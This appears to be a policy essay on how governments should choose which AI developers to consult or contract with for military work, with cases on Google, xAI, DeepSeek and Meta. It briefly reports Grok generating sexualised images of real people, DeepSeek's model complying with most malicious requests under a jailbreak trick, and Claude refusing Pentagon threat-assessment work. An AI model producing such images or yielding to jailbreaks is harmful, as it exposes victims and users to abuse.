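One possible rule is that a government should hear from any developer with relevant knowledge and exclude it from a role only for reasons related to that role. Google's history is an easy test of this rule because the company withdrew voluntarily.

Google gave up Project Maven in 2018, but people with ties to the company continued to advise the US government on defence policy. Andrew Moore, who ran AI at Google's cloud business, served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, who was still advising Google's parent company in 2019, chaired the Defense Innovation Board when it proposed ethical principles for military AI that year. The Pentagon adopted principles based on them in 2020.

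Officials were sensible not to shut Google out in 2018. Its decision not to build a product for the military gave officials no reason to doubt its knowledge of AI. The decision was also temporary, since Google later dropped its pledge on weapons and became one of the Pentagon's main suppliers. If officials had excluded it, they would have lost an adviser and perhaps a future supplier.

A company that stays out of military work for years sees less of how soldiers use AI, so its advice on this should gradually count for less. Withdrawing can also do real damage if the military already depends on the product. Every supplier's contract should therefore require a notice period and help with the handover. Google let its Maven contract run out, which gave the Pentagon time to find a replacement.

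### xAI and a poor safety record

xAI accepted the terms that Anthropic refused, but its model Grok has had some of the industry's most public failures. Besides the antisemitic posts of July 2025, Grok produced sexualised images of real women and of children for users of X around the start of 2026. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature. That same January, Hegseth announced that Grok would join the Pentagon's networks.

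A poor record can justify excluding a supplier, and federal purchasing rules already provide a way to do it. An agency can debar a company for conduct such as fraud or serious failures on earlier contracts. Debarment normally keeps the company out of contracts across the government, and agencies may use it to protect the government but not to punish. The company gets notice and 30 days to respond, and the agency should consider whether the company has fixed the problem. The ban generally lasts no more than three years.

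Grok's failures would not automatically meet that standard. The image scandal involved a consumer product, and a military version that only summarises documents could not repeat it. Still, a company that releases one product without adequate safeguards may do so again, so the Pentagon had good reason to test Grok harder than usual before buying it. xAI's willingness to allow any lawful use doesn't make Grok reliable, so it can't replace those tests.

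Officials should judge Claude in the same way. When Claude refuses to do threat assessments, the Pentagon may hold that against Anthropic because the refusals affect the work, but it shouldn't hold Amodei's essays against the company.

A bad safety record is a much weaker reason to stop listening to a developer. An official who wants to know why Grok's safeguards failed needs to question xAI's engineers. The company's general safety assurances deserve less trust than before, but its incident records may be more useful than those of a developer with fewer failures.

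### Mistral and DeepSeek

"Foreign" is too broad a category to be useful. The British institute mostly tests American models, and most of the large developers that signed the EU's code are American. If Britain or the EU had refused to hear foreign companies, it would have known very little about the most capable systems.

It is better to ask which government could force the developer to act against the buyer. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so DeepSeek might have to hand over data or change a model even if its managers didn't want to. The US has no similar reason to rule out Mistral, which is based in France, a NATO ally, but it would still need to check how the company handled secret data.

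Neither company needs to supply the government to be heard, because anyone, including a foreign company, can comment on a draft federal rule. DeepSeek's engineers might point out that a proposed limit on downloadable models would be easy to evade, and an American official could check that claim without trusting them. A private briefing on weaknesses in US networks is riskier, because visitors could learn sensitive information as well as share it.

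A government can also learn about a foreign model without its maker's help. In September 2025 the US testing centre published a study of DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the study. The Trump administration wanted American AI to win, so it had a reason to welcome that result, but other researchers can repeat the test on the same models.

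### A developer that rejects regulation

No major developer publicly rejects all regulation. Meta probably comes closest, since it refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice and has warned against excessive rules. Officials who want strict rules might see little point in consulting a company like that.

But they could learn a lot from its objections. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball is sceptical of a central AI regulator and finds a practical fault in many proposed laws, which cover any model above a fixed threshold, such as an amount of computing power used in training. Thresholds written before "reasoning" models, which improve through extra training after the main stage, missed some of the most advanced systems. As the technology improves, they will also start to cover small firms. Ball suggests regulating the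 leading companies instead of individual models. A supporter of regulation should want to know about this problem before the law passes.

How much say the developer should have depends on what officials are deciding. A committee considering whether new rules are needed should include someone who thinks they are unnecessary, though this could be an economist instead of a developer. Once a legislature has passed a law, a committee deciding how to apply it can ask the developer which tests are feasible and refuse to reopen the argument about whether to have the law.

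Officials should also avoid giving the most reluctant member a veto. In negotiated rulemaking, a procedure in US law, a committee of affected groups tries to agree on a draft rule, normally unanimously. If the committee fails, the agency writes the rule itself. Members have a reason to compromise because holding out doesn't stop the rule.

### Criteria for any developer

These cases suggest five criteria that officials could apply without asking whether they like a developer's politics:

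1. Publish the reasons for excluding a developer. If some of the evidence is secret, officials can publish a summary and show the rest to a judge and the relevant congressional committees.
2. Judge conduct, not opinion. A model that fails a test, a broken contract or a concealed change can count against a company. An essay, a lawsuit or support for a bill cannot.
3. Use separate standards for supplying and advising. A supplier must be able to do the job on terms the government accepts. An adviser only needs to know something useful, and officials can limit what it learns in return.
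4. Let the developer reply before the decision takes effect. In a real emergency the reply can come afterwards, but someone other than the official who made the decision should consider it.
5. Disclose interests. Advisers should state publicly what they would gain or lose from their advice, and so should the officials who choose them. Many part-time federal advisers already file financial reports, but these are usually confidential.

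The second criterion is the easiest to abuse, because an official who dislikes a company's opinions can usually find some conduct to complain about. Publishing the reasons helps, because outsiders can then compare them with how the government treated other developers that did the same thing. Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest after an ethics review and still got a classified agreement. The Pentagon may be able to explain why Anthropic's refusal was worse, perhaps because the military already depended on Claude. Under these criteria, it would have to give that explanation and let Anthropic respond before barring the company.
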